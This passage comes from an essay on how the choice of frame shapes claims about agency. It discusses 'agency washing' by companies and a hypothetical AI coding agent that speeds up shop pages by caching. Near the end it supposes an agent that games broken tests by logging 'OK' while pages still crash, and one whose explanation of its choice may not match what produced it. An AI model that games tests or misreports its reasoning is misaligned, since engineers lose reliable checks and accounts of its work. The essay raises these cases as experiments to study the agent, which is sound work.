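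Some frames also predict behaviour that others miss. In the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, for example, treating countries as agents helped under some decision rules and not under others. A survey of who regards countries as agents would not have revealed that difference, but it would have been better at predicting whom people will blame. Timaite and Castelle cite research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people are more likely to look for another human to hold accountable, which a causal graph of the robot wouldn't predict.

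### Who chose the frame?

Relational scholars can answer that this reply starts too late, after somebody has chosen the frame. Suchman wants researchers to take responsibility for the "inevitable cuts" that divide people and machines into separate units, because these cuts have consequences, one of which is that work disappears from view. Suchman reports Alexandra Chasin's argument that a "smart" machine presented as saving labour hides the bank staff, programmers and chip workers who make it run.

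Companies can also have a financial interest in the choice of frame. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. If the self-driving car hits someone, the company may prefer a frame in which the car's software, or the person at the wheel, made the decision. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do by having the law treat those products as persons.

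They also point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Revoking a permit changes a car's legal standing but not its software, so a car that would have adapted to an icy road the day before would still adapt the day after. The causal test and the permit therefore concern different things, although the word "agency" is used for both.

The rejoinder is right that the formalism doesn't account for where its frames come from, but this doesn't make its verdicts false. A tobacco company may have selfish reasons for asking whether air pollution causes cancer, but the answer is still yes. The danger is that some questions never get asked. An AI company that tests only its model, for example, won't learn what its staff failed to notice.

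### A coding agent at work

Suppose an online shop uses an AI coding agent to speed up slow web pages. The agent is a language model with fixed weights, connected to tools that edit code, run tests and keep notes between sessions. Engineers write its instructions, review its changes and read customers' complaints. The agent can speed up a page by caching it (storing a ready-made copy) or by rewriting the database query behind it. Caching takes less work, and the agent chooses it 80% of the time.

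An observer could draw the boundary around the model alone, around the model and its tools, or around the whole firm with its staff. Each choice leads to a different prediction about what would make the share of caching change:

- If the system is the model, only different text will change its choices.
- If the system includes the tools, its choices will also change when the effects of caching show up in tests or notes.
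- If the system is the firm, they will change even when the effects show up only in complaints or sales.

An experimenter can tell these apart by altering what caching does and controlling which parts are free to respond. In one version, a server update makes cached pages crash, and the tests detect the crashes. In another, the update makes cached pages show yesterday's prices, which no test checks. The table gives the predicted share of fixes that use caching.

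| Change | Model alone, given the same text as before | Model with tools, staff's instructions held fixed | Whole firm, staff free to respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached pages crash, and tests fail | 80% | Falls within a few test runs | Falls within a few test runs |
| Cached pages show old prices, and tests pass | 80% | 80% | Falls after customers complain |

The prediction in the model's column is almost certain, since fixed weights and the same text should give the same mix of choices. The other two predictions could fail. The agent might ignore the failed tests, or the engineers might ignore the complaints. If caching stays at 80% after weeks of complaints, counting the staff as part of the system hasn't improved the predictions. If it falls, someone who studied only the model and its tools would not have predicted the change.

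The three predictions don't contradict each other, because each holds different things fixed. They compete only when someone uses them to predict the same thing, such as what code the shop will be running next month. The firm is the best frame for that prediction if the engineers do respond. The model with its tools is enough to predict the agent's next edit after a failed test.

Further experiments could show what each system is trying to achieve. Suppose the experimenter breaks the tests so that they pass whenever a page writes "OK" to a log, even if the page then crashes. An agent whose only goal is to pass the tests will make the pages write "OK" and move on, while one whose goal is working pages will keep repairing them. For the firm, the experimenter could make the old prices higher than the new ones, so that the mistake raises revenue without driving customers away. If the engineers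 fixed the mistake when it lost money but leave it alone when it raises revenue, the firm was probably protecting its revenue and not its customers.

Timaite and Castelle would ask other questions, such as whether anyone would blame the agent for the wrong prices. They suggest that blaming current models would be inconsequential, because these models cannot keep learning. That is true of the model alone, but blame can affect the model with its tools. If an engineer's complaint goes into the agent's notes as "never cache prices", it can change every later fix.

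They also ask whether such an agent could answer for what it did, and doubt that a model's after-the-fact explanations reflect what produced its output. An experimenter can test a particular explanation. Suppose the agent says it cached a page because the query took three seconds. The experimenter can start a new session in which the query is fast but the page is slow for another reason, and see whether the agent still chooses caching. If it does, the explanation fails the test and is a poor answer to the engineer who asked for it.

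These experiments might show that only the engineers could have noticed the old prices, which is relevant to who could have prevented the harm. But none of them determines who should refund the customers. Whether the engineers had a duty to look depends on their contracts and the law.
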